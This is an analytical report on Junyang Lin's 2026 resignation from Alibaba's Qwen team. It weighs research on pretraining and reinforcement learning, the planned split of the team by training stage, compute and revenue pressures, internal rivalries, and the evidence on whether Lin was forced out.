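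He wants training and inference (running the model to produce answers) to be "more cleanly decoupled", by which he means software that lets each half continue without waiting for the other. He isn't arguing against integration, since his conclusion lists "tighter train-serve integration" among the future sources of competitive advantage. He doesn't discuss departments or the planned split, and someone could agree with the whole essay and still put pretraining and post-training under different managers.

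### What pretraining leaves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model sometimes produces, and the technical case for Lin's view starts from this limit. Several recent studies have measured how much reinforcement learning depends on earlier training.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on computer-generated arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in a story about zoo animals or schoolteachers, and the number of steps set the difficulty. Generating the problems gave the researchers full control over what a model saw at each stage of training. In the acknowledgments, they thank Lin for comments on an early draft.

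In one experiment, the pretraining data contained many stories of one kind and few of another, and the rare kind appeared only in its simplest, two-step form. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on both kinds. When the rare stories made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data or less, the models failed to transfer their skills to those stories. At 1 percent, reinforcement learning worked even on 20-step problems. A pretraining group that doesn't know what the post-training group plans to teach could easily leave out that 1 percent.

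The researchers also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model learns from a narrower selection of data. They gave each model the same total computation and varied the split between mid-training and reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent. Using most of the computation for mid-training gave the highest first-attempt accuracy on moderately harder problems, while the hardest problems needed more reinforcement learning. Whoever chooses the split therefore has to consider both stages.

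In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, described a larger experiment. They pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One model was pretrained only on general material, such as web pages, mathematics and code. For another, questions with worked answers made up a fifth of the data. After the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the first model averaged 37.92 on eight tests and the second averaged 56.66.

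Akter and colleagues also doubled the first model's fine-tuning data to see whether it could catch up. Its average score before reinforcement learning rose from 26.62 to 34.01, still below the 37.33 of the weakest model that had seen reasoning data in pretraining. The test somewhat favored pretraining, because the other models had seen about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data at that stage, probably far more than the extra fine-tuning supplied. Even so, the result fits Lin's view that post-training can't easily make up for a gap in pretraining.

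Sometimes a model needs very little preparation for reinforcement learning to work. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models learned each operation almost perfectly but had never seen the two combined. On problems that required both, reinforcement learning left the two Qwen models at zero. The third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, improved to 47.6 percent because it had occasionally produced a correct answer by chance. After training on only 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4 percent of the problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2 percent.

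### When post-training exposes a weak base

Information also needs to flow from post-training back to the earlier stages. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen's correct answers gradually became longer and its scores rose. Llama tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

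The researchers, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, suspected that the pretraining was responsible. They trained Llama further on 200 billion tokens, mainly carefully filtered web pages about mathematics. They then made three versions by training it on another 20 billion tokens with more worked solutions, using different kinds of solutions for each version. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics. The choice of data mattered a great deal, and one popular collection of mathematical web pages barely helped.

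OctoThinker supports Lin's argument because the problem became visible only in post-training, but fixing it required changing an earlier stage. It also shows that separate groups can fix such a problem. Wang and colleagues didn't work for Meta and had no say in how it pretrained Llama. They downloaded the finished model and fixed it by training it on another 220 billion tokens. An integrated team might have avoided this extra training by including the right data in the original run.

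A separate pretraining group also needs a reliable way to tell whether a base model is ready to hand over. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, models with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of extra training scored about the same on ordinary tests, but the 100-billion-token model did better after reinforcement learning. A group that relied on those tests would have seen no reason to train past 70 billion tokens.

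In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) report results that suggest a simpler handover may be possible. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of the two stages. The pretraining loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next item in its data, was a good predictor of how well the model would solve puzzles after reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, where longer pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning. If this holds for large models, a pretraining group could focus on lowering the loss and then hand the model over for post-training.

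But the two groups would still have to share their computing power, and neither could settle the split by itself. For Shen and colleagues' 20-million-parameter model, the share that reinforcement learning should receive rose from 5 percent to 32 percent as the total budget grew.

The largest models in these studies had 8 billion parameters, compared with 235 billion in the largest Qwen3 model. None of the studies compared ways of organizing people. Their findings are good reasons for the groups to exchange information and plan together, but whether the groups also need the same manager depends on how well a company coordinates its departments.

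### Infrastructure for both stages

Pretraining and reinforcement learning put different demands on infrastructure. A pretraining run works steadily through a prepared dataset. Reinforcement learning switches between generating answers, checking them and updating the model, and the answers vary greatly in length. A system tuned only for pretraining can waste much of its capacity on reinforcement learning.

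Jingren Zhou saw the same problem. In *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale*, he notes that agents create new demands for asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which the system generates attempts and updates the model at the same time. In the 2025 interview that Pandaily translated, he said Alibaba would optimize its cloud and its models together.

The two men therefore seem to have agreed on the engineering, but they had different reasons to care about who controlled it. Lin wanted more independence for his team's infrastructure, while Jingren Zhou also had to think about the rest of the lab and Alibaba Cloud's paying customers.

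### An example: Qwen3's thinking modes

With Qwen3, for example, the team changed its mind within three months about whether one model should both reason at length and answer directly. In April 2025 it released models that could do both, and Lin presented the two modes in a conference talk that year (AI Engineer, 2025). In July the team separated them again, releasing an "Instruct" model for direct answers and a "Thinking" model for reasoning. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this a reversal. He was also surprised that the Thinking model did worse than the Instruct model on one of his usual tests, drawing a pelican on a bicycle.

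In his essay, Lin writes that the team had hoped for a model that would judge for itself how long to think, but that the two modes need different training data and different behavior. Businesses that use a model to label or rewrite thousands of texts want short, cheap answers in a fixed format, while a reasoning model has to use more tokens and explore several approaches. Lin writes that both modes perform worse if developers don't choose the combined data carefully, and he admits that the team "did not get everything right". Many customers also still wanted a cheap model for direct answers.

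Jingren Zhou called hybrid models an important trend in the April interview. He had also said it was difficult to teach one model two different patterns of output.

No outlet has reported who did what during the reversal. The table illustrates how the work might have passed between the groups that LatePost listed for the planned split.

| Task | In the integrated team | Under the functional split |
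|---|---|---|
| Learn what customers want | Cloud staff tell the Qwen team | Cloud staff tell the text group |
| Decide to separate the modes | Lin | The heads of text and post-training, or Jingren Zhou if they disagree |
| Prepare new training data | Qwen's post-training group | The post-training group |
| Run the new training | Qwen's post-training and infrastructure staff, with help from PAI | The post-training group and whoever runs its infrastructure |
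| Adapt models that also handle images | Qwen's vision staff | The multimodal group |
| Change the pretraining data, if necessary | Qwen's pretraining group | The pretraining group, which also has requests from other teams |

The July models were updates, so the team probably reused its existing base models and made most of the changes in post-training. A specialized post-training group could have done that work well too. The split would have mattered more for the decision itself, which Lin could make alone, and for any request for new pretraining data.

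In less than a year, the team combined the modes, separated them and combined them again in Qwen3.5. *Qwen3.5 最佳实践* ("Qwen3.5 best practices"), part of the documentation for the training tool ms-swift, describes Qwen3.5 as a multimodal model with hybrid thinking. Qwen3.5 would also have been awkward to divide between a text group and a multimodal group, because one model handles both text and images.

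Lin's explanation of the July reversal contains an argument for specialization. He writes that separating the two product lines let teams solve the data and training problems of each mode "more cleanly". He was writing about separating models, and the same people may have worked on both, but separate groups can bring the same benefit when two jobs require different skills.

### The case for specialized groups

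Alibaba never published a technical argument for the split, so the case for it rests mostly on the nature of the work and the lab's circumstances.

Pretraining and post-training do call for different expertise. In Akter and colleagues' experiments, pretraining benefited most from large, varied reasoning data, while fine-tuning depended more on data quality. Models with reasoning data in pretraining had an average score of 44.99 after fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen set, but only 31.54 after fine-tuning on a much larger, more varied one. Someone good at assembling trillions of tokens for pretraining may not be the best person to select a million excellent examples for fine-tuning.

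Specialization also becomes more attractive as a lab grows. In a team of about 100, one leader can follow most of the work and hear about problems directly. That is harder with several hundred people, especially if they include experts in robotics, speech and video. A large pretraining group can also assign people full-time to cleaning data or recovering failed training runs.

A shared pretraining group that answered to the whole lab could have served it more fairly. Steven Hoi's staff could have asked for more pictures of phone screens in the next run to help MAI-UI, and the group would have weighed their request equally with those from Lin's staff. The split would also have reduced the duplicated work on images and speech.

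But a group that serves many internal teams may serve none of them especially well. Hoi might want phone screens, while the speech team wants recordings and the text group wants more program code, all from the same limited budget. Under the integrated structure, Qwen's priorities usually came first, which was unfair to other teams but gave the Qwen models a clear direction.

Alibaba also had reason to worry about relying on one person. Lin was already covering for Binyuan Hui on Qwen Code, so his resignation left a larger gap. Specialized groups with their own heads would have made each departure less serious, but Alibaba would have shifted some of its dependence to Jingren Zhou, who would have had to settle more disputes.

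The timing of the reorganization is harder to defend. LatePost observed that companies often reorganize research teams after a clear setback, whereas Qwen was well regarded outside Alibaba and its morale was good. Some executives were dissatisfied with Qwen3.5, but nobody has reported that they blamed the integrated structure.

As a compromise, the lab could have created specialized groups and still made one person responsible for each Qwen model, with authority over its data and schedule from start to finish. That would have kept much of what Lin wanted while giving other teams access to the same specialists. No report mentions whether Alibaba considered this.

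### ByteDance, Tencent and Meta

LatePost and Caixin compared Alibaba with three other companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develops its Doubao models in a division called Seed. According to LatePost, Seed let several teams compete on the same problem but organized work on the main Doubao models by training stage. The summary of Caixin's profile also says that the Doubao team separated pretraining from post-training. ByteDance thus had the division by training stage that Tongyi Lab was planning, but it also allowed the kind of duplicate work that the plan would have reduced.

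According to LatePost, Tencent moved in the opposite direction. Changes in 2025 put its model training and infrastructure teams under Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher. This is close to what Lin wanted, at least at the leadership level.

Tencent still had specialists at lower levels of the organization. *ML Infrastructure*, a 2026 presentation by Sheng, the company's head of reinforcement learning infrastructure, lists separate infrastructure teams for pretraining, inference and post-training with reinforcement learning. The pretraining team tries to get as much work as possible out of the chips, while the inference team has to meet the response times that different products need. The post-training team designs its systems and training methods together, much as Lin recommended in January. So a company can put all the stages under one leader and still keep specialized groups below that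 leader, as the Qwen team had also done on a smaller scale.

Yao spoke about "vertical integration" at the same January conference as Lin, but in ChinaTalk's translation he was discussing whether one company should develop both a model and the product built on it. He thought this still worked for consumer chatbots, while business tools were moving toward separate developers. In these remarks, he did not address whether pretraining and post-training staff should work together.

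The only evidence about Meta is a brief mention in the summary of Caixin's report on the resignation. That mention doesn't explain how strictly Meta separated the stages or whether one person supervised both.

Apart from Sheng's presentation, these descriptions date from March 2026. LatePost noted that several large Chinese technology companies had reorganized their model teams more than once in the previous year or two, so the arrangements may well have changed since.

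Even accurate descriptions couldn't show which structure produces better models. The companies differ in computing power, data, money and staff, any of which could matter more than who reports to whom. They also have different aims. ByteDance kept its models closed and had a very popular chatbot, Doubao, while Qwen's reputation came largely from models that anyone could download. If Doubao won more users, the reason might be its advertising or its place in ByteDance's other apps.

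Cause and effect are also difficult to separate. A company may reorganize because its models are disappointing, and the new structure will then look like the cause of problems it was meant to solve. Large models take months to develop, so a model released just after a reorganization may be mostly the work of the old teams. ByteDance's internal races, with several teams working on the same problem, could in principle provide a fairer comparison, but LatePost didn't report whether those teams were organized differently.

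## Compute, staff, revenue and internal competition

Reports on the departures describe several tensions besides the planned split. The Qwen team was short of chips and staff, Alibaba wanted more revenue from its models, some executives were disappointed with Qwen3.5, and one insider said Lin had to compete with other research leaders in the lab. Most of these problems were months or years old by March 2026. They may explain why Lin was ready to leave, but the split better explains the timing.

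### Chips and staff

Cheng reports that the Qwen team had released the weights of more than 400 models since 2023. That total must count every size and version separately, since Qwen3 alone launched with eight models. It was still a lot of work for a core team of just over 100 people, who were also trying to build a flagship model to match the best in the world.

36Kr compared the team with ByteDance's Seed division, but sources disagree on Seed's size. 36Kr's English text puts it at nearly 1,000 people, while Cheng's adaptation for KrASIA puts it at close to 2,000. *Alibaba Aims to Become a “Token Factory” in the AI Agent Era* (Sun, 2026) also gives 2,000 but credits only "news reports", so this may be the same figure repeated.

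Seed's work was also broader than the Qwen team's. It makes the video generator Seedance, for example, whereas Alibaba's Wan team handled video. A fairer comparison is with all of Tongyi Lab's model teams, which together had a few hundred people. Seed was probably at least twice that size, even if the lower figure is right.

ByteDance budgeted nearly 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for AI in 2026, more than half of it for chips, according to the software-written summary of Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026). ByteDance had reportedly bought more AI chips than any other Chinese company.

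None of these reports gives the Qwen team's share of Alibaba's chips. Several Qwen insiders told 36Kr that limited computing power and infrastructure support had long slowed their work, but almost any research team would like more chips. When staff asked Jingren Zhou about the problem on 4 March, he admitted that resources were tight. His admission is stronger evidence because he had reason to play the problem down, and it fits Lin's remark in January that deliveries took up most of his team's computing power.

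A company that sells computing power can still leave its own researchers short of it, because paying customers want the same chips. Alibaba Cloud earns money that month if it rents a thousand chips to a start-up, whereas the Qwen team might use them for a week to test a new mixture of pretraining data and learn only that the mixture doesn't work.

The Qwen app also competed for chips, since every answer to a user takes computing power. The newsletter Recode China AI predicted that the app's growth would draw chips away from research, and that Lin's access to them would shrink if he led only one part of a divided team. Both predictions are plausible, but the newsletter gives no figures for either.

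The shortage may have led an earlier Qwen leader to leave Alibaba. Chang Zhou, Lin's predecessor, cited a lack of computing resources when he left for ByteDance in 2024, according to the same Caixin summary. Sun reports that Zhou took more than a dozen key members with him. Lin stayed, and neither LatePost nor 36Kr reports that he gave the shortage as his reason when he later resigned.

### How open weights affect revenue

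Alibaba had a business reason to give its models away. A source close to Alibaba Cloud told Lu that the company expected models to become infrastructure, and expected to make most of its money by renting customers the computing power to run them. It did not expect models alone to protect it from competitors. Free models would make Alibaba known worldwide and help it sell that computing power.

In Cheng's account, developers and universities try a free model and report its faults, which helps the team improve the next one. Some organizations then put the model into daily use and buy services from Alibaba Cloud. For example, a robotics company might start with a small Qwen vision model on its own computers and later rent Alibaba's chips to train a larger one.

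Alibaba published the weights of its largest Qwen3.5 model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, under a licence that lets anyone use them free of charge, so customers can run the model without going through Alibaba. The company also sells API access to Qwen3.5-Plus, a version it runs on its own servers. When the article *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* appeared, the price was $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens.

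In its description of the free model, the Qwen team recommends the paid version to customers who don't want to maintain their own servers. The team says the paid version has extra features, such as built-in tools and room for a million tokens at once. But the same description appears in a catalogue of models that run on Dell's servers, and a company with one of those servers can use the free model without paying Alibaba. A rival cloud provider can also run the model and charge less than Alibaba.

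LatePost, in Geopolitechs' translation, reported that some people had questioned whether open models reduced Alibaba's API sales. ByteDance did not have this problem because it controlled access to its closed models. Nobody has published an estimate of what Alibaba lost, and downloads are a poor guide because a student who runs a small Qwen model on a laptop, for example, would probably never have paid for the API. The gains from releasing open models are also hard to measure, and Cheng points out that Meta's returns from Llama are just as hard to find in its accounts.

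Insiders said that Jingren Zhou had defined the open-source strategy, according to the summary of Caixin's *The Alibaba Engineer Behind Qwen Who Walked Away* (2026). If open weights hurt API sales, Zhou, who was Lin's manager and whose lab was planning the split, was at least partly responsible. The dispute was therefore not simply between an open-source idealist and managers who wanted money.

There is better evidence of a disagreement over what the team should work on. According to the summary of Caixin's report on the resignation, Alibaba Cloud was prioritizing AI for particular industries and preferred staff who focused on applications to those who worked only on the underlying models. Sun writes that product teams often had to take whatever suited the lab's technical preferences. For example, an insurer might need a model that reads claim forms without mistakes, while the lab is more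 interested in a new architecture.

Recode China AI's writer guesses that Alibaba used to judge the Qwen team by downloads and derivative models, and suspects that it then began to expect help with cloud sales and the consumer app. Such a change would have been hard for a research team, though Caixin's summary describes Lin as an advocate of applying large models to real problems.

### Cloud market shares

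Lu uses figures from the market research firm IDC to argue that Qwen's popularity had not made Alibaba Cloud the market leader. In the first half of 2025, Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, had 49.2 percent of China's "AI cloud market" and Alibaba Cloud had 27 percent.

That description of the market is misleading because IDC counted only the tokens customers used when calling models on public clouds, 536.7 trillion in all (Yicai, 2025). The count doesn't measure revenue, and it leaves out customers who run open models on their own machines. Alibaba Cloud itself objected to that omission and compared the count to the tip of an iceberg, according to KrASIA's *Who leads China’s AI cloud race?* The objection is fair, but it also implies that many Qwen users were not paying Alibaba for each request.

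Alibaba Cloud led by revenue. Omdia, another research firm, valued the AI cloud market at 22.3 billion yuan for the half-year and gave Alibaba the largest share, according to GMT8 Press (2025). IDC's revenue figures, reported in an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, also put Alibaba first. Alibaba led again when a third firm, Frost & Sullivan, counted daily calls only to models that companies had developed themselves.

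| What the researchers counted, first half of 2025 | Alibaba | ByteDance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used on public clouds (IDC) | 27% | 49.2% | Lu |
| AI cloud market by value (Omdia) | 35.8% | 14.8% | GMT8 Press |
| Revenue from AI cloud services (IDC) | 23% | nearly 13% | MEXC |
| Daily calls to companies' own models (Frost & Sullivan) | 17.7% | 14.1% | KrASIA |

The market ByteDance led was still tiny. KrASIA multiplied IDC's token count by the price of one Doubao model and valued the whole market at 500 to 600 million yuan. This must be a yearly rate, because IDC's count covers half a year and comes to only about 270 million yuan at that price. Alibaba Cloud's revenue in 2024 was more than 80 billion yuan, so losing API sales to free models would hardly have affected its results.

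But the market was growing very quickly. Volcano Engine set a 2026 revenue target of more than 10 billion yuan for model services and then raised it, according to LatePost figures in CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). The original target was nearly twenty times KrASIA's estimate for the whole market in 2025. Volcano Engine also kept its lead in tokens as competition increased, with a 49.5 percent share for the full year, according to KrASIA's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*.

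Sun reports that Alibaba Cloud's AI-related revenue had at least doubled year on year for nine quarters in a row. Its executives still had reason to worry about missing a large new market, and the Qwen team was an obvious place to look for more sales because it gave away its best work.

### OpenRouter and the Qwen app

Qwen was absent from OpenRouter's top five in late February, although four of the five were Chinese models with open weights. OpenRouter (2026) ranked MiniMax M2.5 first, with 2.83 trillion tokens in the week, ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. This suggests that open models can bring in customers, but developers using this commercial service chose Qwen's rivals.

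The week Lu cites was also a poor test of Qwen3.5, because Alibaba presented the model on the first day of that week, 16 February, which was Lunar New Year's Eve. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts OpenRouter's volume at just over 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion.

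Rankings on OpenRouter also change quickly. In the week of 30 March to 5 April, a free version of the next model, Qwen3.6 Plus, came first with 4.6 trillion tokens, according to CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). Because this version was free, its usage doesn't prove commercial success. For July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) lists a top five without Qwen, while Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, puts the Qwen family fourth. The two rankings may cover different weeks, or Minevich may have added several Qwen models together.

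Alibaba also wanted Qwen to succeed with consumers. Recode China AI reports that the company spent 3 billion yuan promoting the Qwen app around the Lunar New Year. According to QuestMobile figures in Zhang's article, the app peaked at 73.5 million daily users over the holiday, compared with 145 million for ByteDance's Doubao and 40.5 million for Tencent's Yuanbao.

LatePost concluded that the campaign had not significantly narrowed the gap with Doubao. That seems harsh for an app launched only in November. QuestMobile put Qwen's growth at 940 percent, the highest of the three, which implies that it started with about 7 million daily users. But these figures are holiday peaks during a subsidy war, and some people may have opened the app only for the offers. Cheng also gives a much higher figure for Doubao, close to 200 million daily users.

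The remaining gap helps to explain why Alibaba's leaders wanted the model team to work more closely with the people who made products.

### The reception of Qwen3.5

Some Alibaba executives were not fully satisfied with Qwen3.5 and called it a "half-finished product", according to Geopolitechs' translation of a LatePost report. LatePost did not name the executives or say what they thought was missing.

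The published results were good, though uneven. In Alibaba's own tests, the largest model beat GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, three leading American models of the time, on 28 of 44 vision benchmarks. On language tasks it usually beat at least one of the three but not all, according to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough for a laptop, beat an OpenAI open-weight model more than ten times its size on most language tests, but not on reasoning or programming.

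Outside opinion was also mostly favorable. Willison thought the models exceptionally good, and Elon Musk praised the "intelligence density" of the small ones, Caixin reports. Recode China AI was less enthusiastic, calling Qwen3.5-Plus ambitious but not the best open model available. It noted that Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai had been challenging Qwen for six months.

When executives called Qwen3.5 half-finished, they may have meant the series as a whole, since four of the small models did not appear until 2 March. Or they may have been thinking of what customers pay for. A business that wants an AI programmer cares more about reasoning and code than about performance on vision tests. According to Lu, Kimi K2.5, not Qwen3.5, was the most popular model on OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent.

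Under either reading, the executives and the benchmark results could both be right. But LatePost did not report that anyone held Lin responsible for the model's faults. Any shortage of chips and staff would also help explain an unfinished product, and Lin's managers controlled those resources.

### The race with Steven Hoi and Hao Zhou

Lu's insider linked Lin's exit to an internal competition like those at ByteDance's Seed. Several large Chinese internet companies run such competitions when a project is especially important or its outcome is uncertain. The insider said that Lin had been competing with Steven Hoi and that Hao Zhou could be the next competitor.

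Hoi joined Alibaba in February 2025 as chief scientist of its Intelligent Information Business Group, where he worked on multimodal models and on agents for consumer products. That September he moved to Tongyi Lab, where he, Lin and later Hao Zhou reported to Jingren Zhou.

Competition between teams can be worthwhile when nobody knows which approach is better. For example, one team can build a phone agent that works from pictures of the screen while another builds one that works from the code behind it. But rival teams have less reason to share what they learn, although Hoi's group did build MAI-UI on the Qwen team's vision model.

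In the insider's account, Lin appears to have been winning the internal competition. Hoi's results were reportedly disappointing, while Lin's team delivered Qwen3.5 over the holiday. Lu's article doesn't explain why Lin would leave after a success that should have strengthened his position. Perhaps the success didn't make him secure, because a new rival of equal rank arrived anyway.

Little evidence corroborates the race. LatePost reported that Lin's and Hoi's groups did similar work, but it did not describe a contest between them. Recode China AI writes that Jingren Zhou personally recruited Hao Zhou and that Lin did not easily accept the new arrangement, but this may not be independent information. The claim that the race drove Lin out comes from one unnamed person.

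A race needs two or more teams that can do the same job. The split would have given each group its own job and merged the duplicates, so if Tongyi Lab had carried out the plan as 36Kr described it, much of the contest between Lin and Hoi would have ended.

The two accounts still fit together, with the race coming before the split. By early 2026 the lab had overlapping projects and several senior researchers of similar standing. One way to end the overlap was to divide the work among those researchers, with Hao Zhou probably taking post-training. Both the race and the split meant that people outside Lin's team would do work he had led or wanted to lead.

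The timing suggests that the plan to split Lin's team mattered more than his rivalry with Hoi. Lin had worked alongside Hoi in the lab for about six months without resigning, and in October 2025 he expanded into robotics, a field that overlapped with Hoi's. Shortly before Lin left, Hao Zhou arrived and the lab planned to break up Lin's team. The rivalry probably made that plan harder for Lin to accept, since the split would have left him as one of several leaders competing for Jingren Zhou's support.

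## How the departures unfolded and whether Lin was pushed out

On the evening of 2 March 2026, Junyang Lin's team published four small Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters. LatePost, in Geopolitechs' translation, reported that Lin submitted his resignation the following afternoon. Alibaba later gave a reporter the text of Eddie Wu's letter accepting the resignation, and VentureBeat's *Did Alibaba just kneecap its powerful Qwen AI team?* (2026) includes that text.

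| Beijing time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, evening | The Qwen team releases the small Qwen3.5 models | Taibo |
| 3 March, afternoon | Lin submits his resignation, and a small circle in the team hears of it | LatePost, in Geopolitechs |
| 4 March, 00:11 | Lin posts on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." | 36Kr, in Geopolitechs |
| 4 March, about 13:00 | Alibaba's leaders meet Tongyi Lab staff | 36Kr, in Geopolitechs |
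| 4 March, about 14:00 | Lin tells his colleagues on WeChat to carry on | 36Kr, in Geopolitechs |
| 5 March | Eddie Wu writes that Alibaba has accepted the resignation | VentureBeat |
| 7 March | Lin's last day | Summary of Caixin's profile |

*Shockwaves at Alibaba Qwen* (Vonng, 2026), a blog post that reproduces many of the messages on X, dates Lin's announcement to 3 March. The date differs only because of time zones, since 00:11 on 4 March in Beijing was still the morning of 3 March in California.

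For most of 4 March it was unclear whether Lin was leaving Alibaba or only Qwen. His post mentioned only Qwen, and Taibo suggested that he might move to another part of the company. Recode China AI's source said he had not yet left the company, but the newsletter also cited an account of the staff meeting that gave him little chance of coming back. In a message that afternoon, Lin told his "Qwen brothers" that everything was fine and to keep working as planned. He may have meant that he would return, or just that he didn't want his colleagues to stop work on his account. Willison thought that day that Alibaba might still keep some of the people who were leaving. Wu's letter the next day settled whether Lin was leaving Alibaba.

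The end of the timeline is less certain than the beginning, because the only source for Lin's last day being 7 March, a Saturday, is the software-written summary of Caixin's profile. According to the summary, Lin had finished his resignation procedures by 3 March and posted "A Toast to Myself" on WeChat, then posted an emotional farewell there on his last day. He may have done his paperwork on 3 March, and Alibaba may have taken two more days to accept it. A last day on 7 March would also fit what Recode China AI's source said.

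### Who else left that week

Bowen Yu's exact departure date is unclear. Caixin reported that he resigned on Wednesday, 4 March. LatePost wrote that he formally left on "the same day" as Lin, which could mean 3 or 4 March. Zhang counted Lin as the third senior person to leave that year, which suggests that Yu left before Lin. Perhaps Yu told his managers on one day and formally left on another.

If Yu resigned before Lin, he can't have been following him. Yu's exit might have contributed to Lin's by showing Lin that the planned changes were already affecting the people who worked for him. KrASIA's sources said Alibaba recruited Hao Zhou to take over Yu's job. But if Yu resigned on 4 March, he may have left because Lin did.

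Kaixin Li, who had worked on Qwen3.5 and on the team's vision and programming models, announced their departure on X the same day. VentureBeat calls Li an intern, while 36Kr, in Willison's machine translation, calls Li a core contributor with a doctorate from the National University of Singapore. Both can be true, since doctoral students often work on large models as interns. 36Kr also reported that many young researchers resigned that day, but it did not name them or give a number.

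Binyuan Hui had left for Meta in January, but he posted his farewell, "bye qwen, me too", after Lin's announcement in March, which confused several reporters. *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) and VentureBeat both listed him among the core members who announced that they were leaving after Lin did. Of the three men who had led parts of Qwen, only Lin and Yu left in March.

Tongyi Lab was already losing senior researchers in 2025. According to Taibo, Zhijie Yan, who led its speech team, left in February; Liefeng Bo, who led a vision team, left in April; and Fei Huang, a former head of language processing, left in December. Bo reportedly went to Tencent and Yan to the online retailer JD.com. All three left before any outlet reported a plan to divide the Qwen team. Alibaba would therefore probably have lost some people in 2026 even without the plan, but the earlier pattern does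 not by itself explain why Lin and Yu left within a few days of each other.

### Chen Cheng's post

The main evidence that Lin didn't leave freely is a reply to his post on X. Chen Cheng, a colleague, wrote in English, "I know leaving wasn't your choice." Chen also wrote of being heartbroken and unable to imagine Qwen without Lin, and recalled that they had launched the small models together the night before.

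Taibo describes Chen as a contributor to Qwen and a maintainer of the "Magic Community", evidently a machine translation of the Chinese name of ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing AI models. On Product Hunt, a website where people announce new products, a user called "chen cheng" gives their occupation as "devops", the work of releasing software and keeping it running. The profile lists about 20 Qwen launches, the latest being Qwen3.5. It may belong to someone else with the same name, but a devops job would fit Chen's account of the launch.

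Someone who prepared releases with Lin would have known whether he seemed to be planning to leave. Chen may also have been in the small circle that heard the news on 3 March, or Lin may have explained his reasons privately. But no outlet reports that Chen took part in the discussions between Lin and Jingren Zhou, and Chen didn't say what "I know" was based on.

Chen probably wrote quickly. The launch took place on the evening of 2 March, and Lin's post appeared just after midnight on 4 March. "Last night" makes sense if Chen was still awake and still thought of it as 3 March. Chen was sympathizing with a friend and had no reason to choose words as carefully as a witness would.

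Even if Chen knew the whole story, the sentence is ambiguous. "Leaving" could mean leaving Qwen or leaving Alibaba. "Wasn't your choice" could mean that a manager ordered Lin to go, but friends also say this of someone who resigns because the job has become unbearable, for example after half of their department is given to a colleague.

Other people soon turned Chen's remark into a firmer claim. VentureBeat wrote that Chen had "explicitly alluded to a forced departure", but its quotation leaves out the sentence about the launch, the only part about something Chen saw directly. On X, the user dotey wrote that it wasn't Lin's own decision and cited only Chen's reply. The post, which dotey compiled with help from the AI chatbots Grok and Claude, also quoted another user, Jiacheng You, who said Alibaba Cloud had "kicked out" Lin. A user called Rainier thought Lin had been pushed out, given that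 he was still discussing problems and releasing models the night before. Vonng reproduces all of this and warns that some of it is hard to verify. None of these people offered evidence of their own, so the claim still rests on Chen's remark.

Li's posts are clearer, but they concern Li's own departure. Li wrote that "Qwen could have had a Singapore base, all thanks to Junyang", and that with Lin gone there was "no reason left to stay here". A Singapore office would have suited Li, who had studied there. The posts are good evidence that Li left because of Lin's exit and the loss of the plan Lin had supported. They don't explain why Lin left, and neither VentureBeat nor Vonng independently confirms that Alibaba had planned a Singapore office.

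### Whether Alibaba dismissed him

People who say Lin's exit was not voluntary may mean that Alibaba dismissed him, that it told him to accept a smaller job and he refused, or that he resigned over a disagreement he couldn't win. The evidence for these possibilities is not equally strong.

Dismissal has the least support. LatePost reported that Lin submitted his own resignation, and TechNode's short report repeats this. He could still have been dismissed, since companies sometimes ask people to resign so that they can leave with dignity. Wu's statement that Alibaba had "accepted" the resignation doesn't rule this out, because a company would use the same polite wording in both cases.

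LatePost's report that the resignation surprised Alibaba is stronger evidence that Lin wasn't pushed out, since managers who had demanded it would have expected it. However, one executive might have known what another didn't, and Alibaba had an interest in appearing surprised. But LatePost also spoke to several people close to the matter, who regretted his exit and said he really loved Qwen. They had good reason to mention a dismissal if they knew of one.

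The planned reorganization also suggests that Alibaba didn't intend to fire Lin. LatePost described a reduction in what he managed, which would make little sense if he were about to lose his job. Alibaba doesn't seem to have had a successor ready either. After Lin left, Jingren Zhou took over temporarily and Dayiheng Liu covered several functions.

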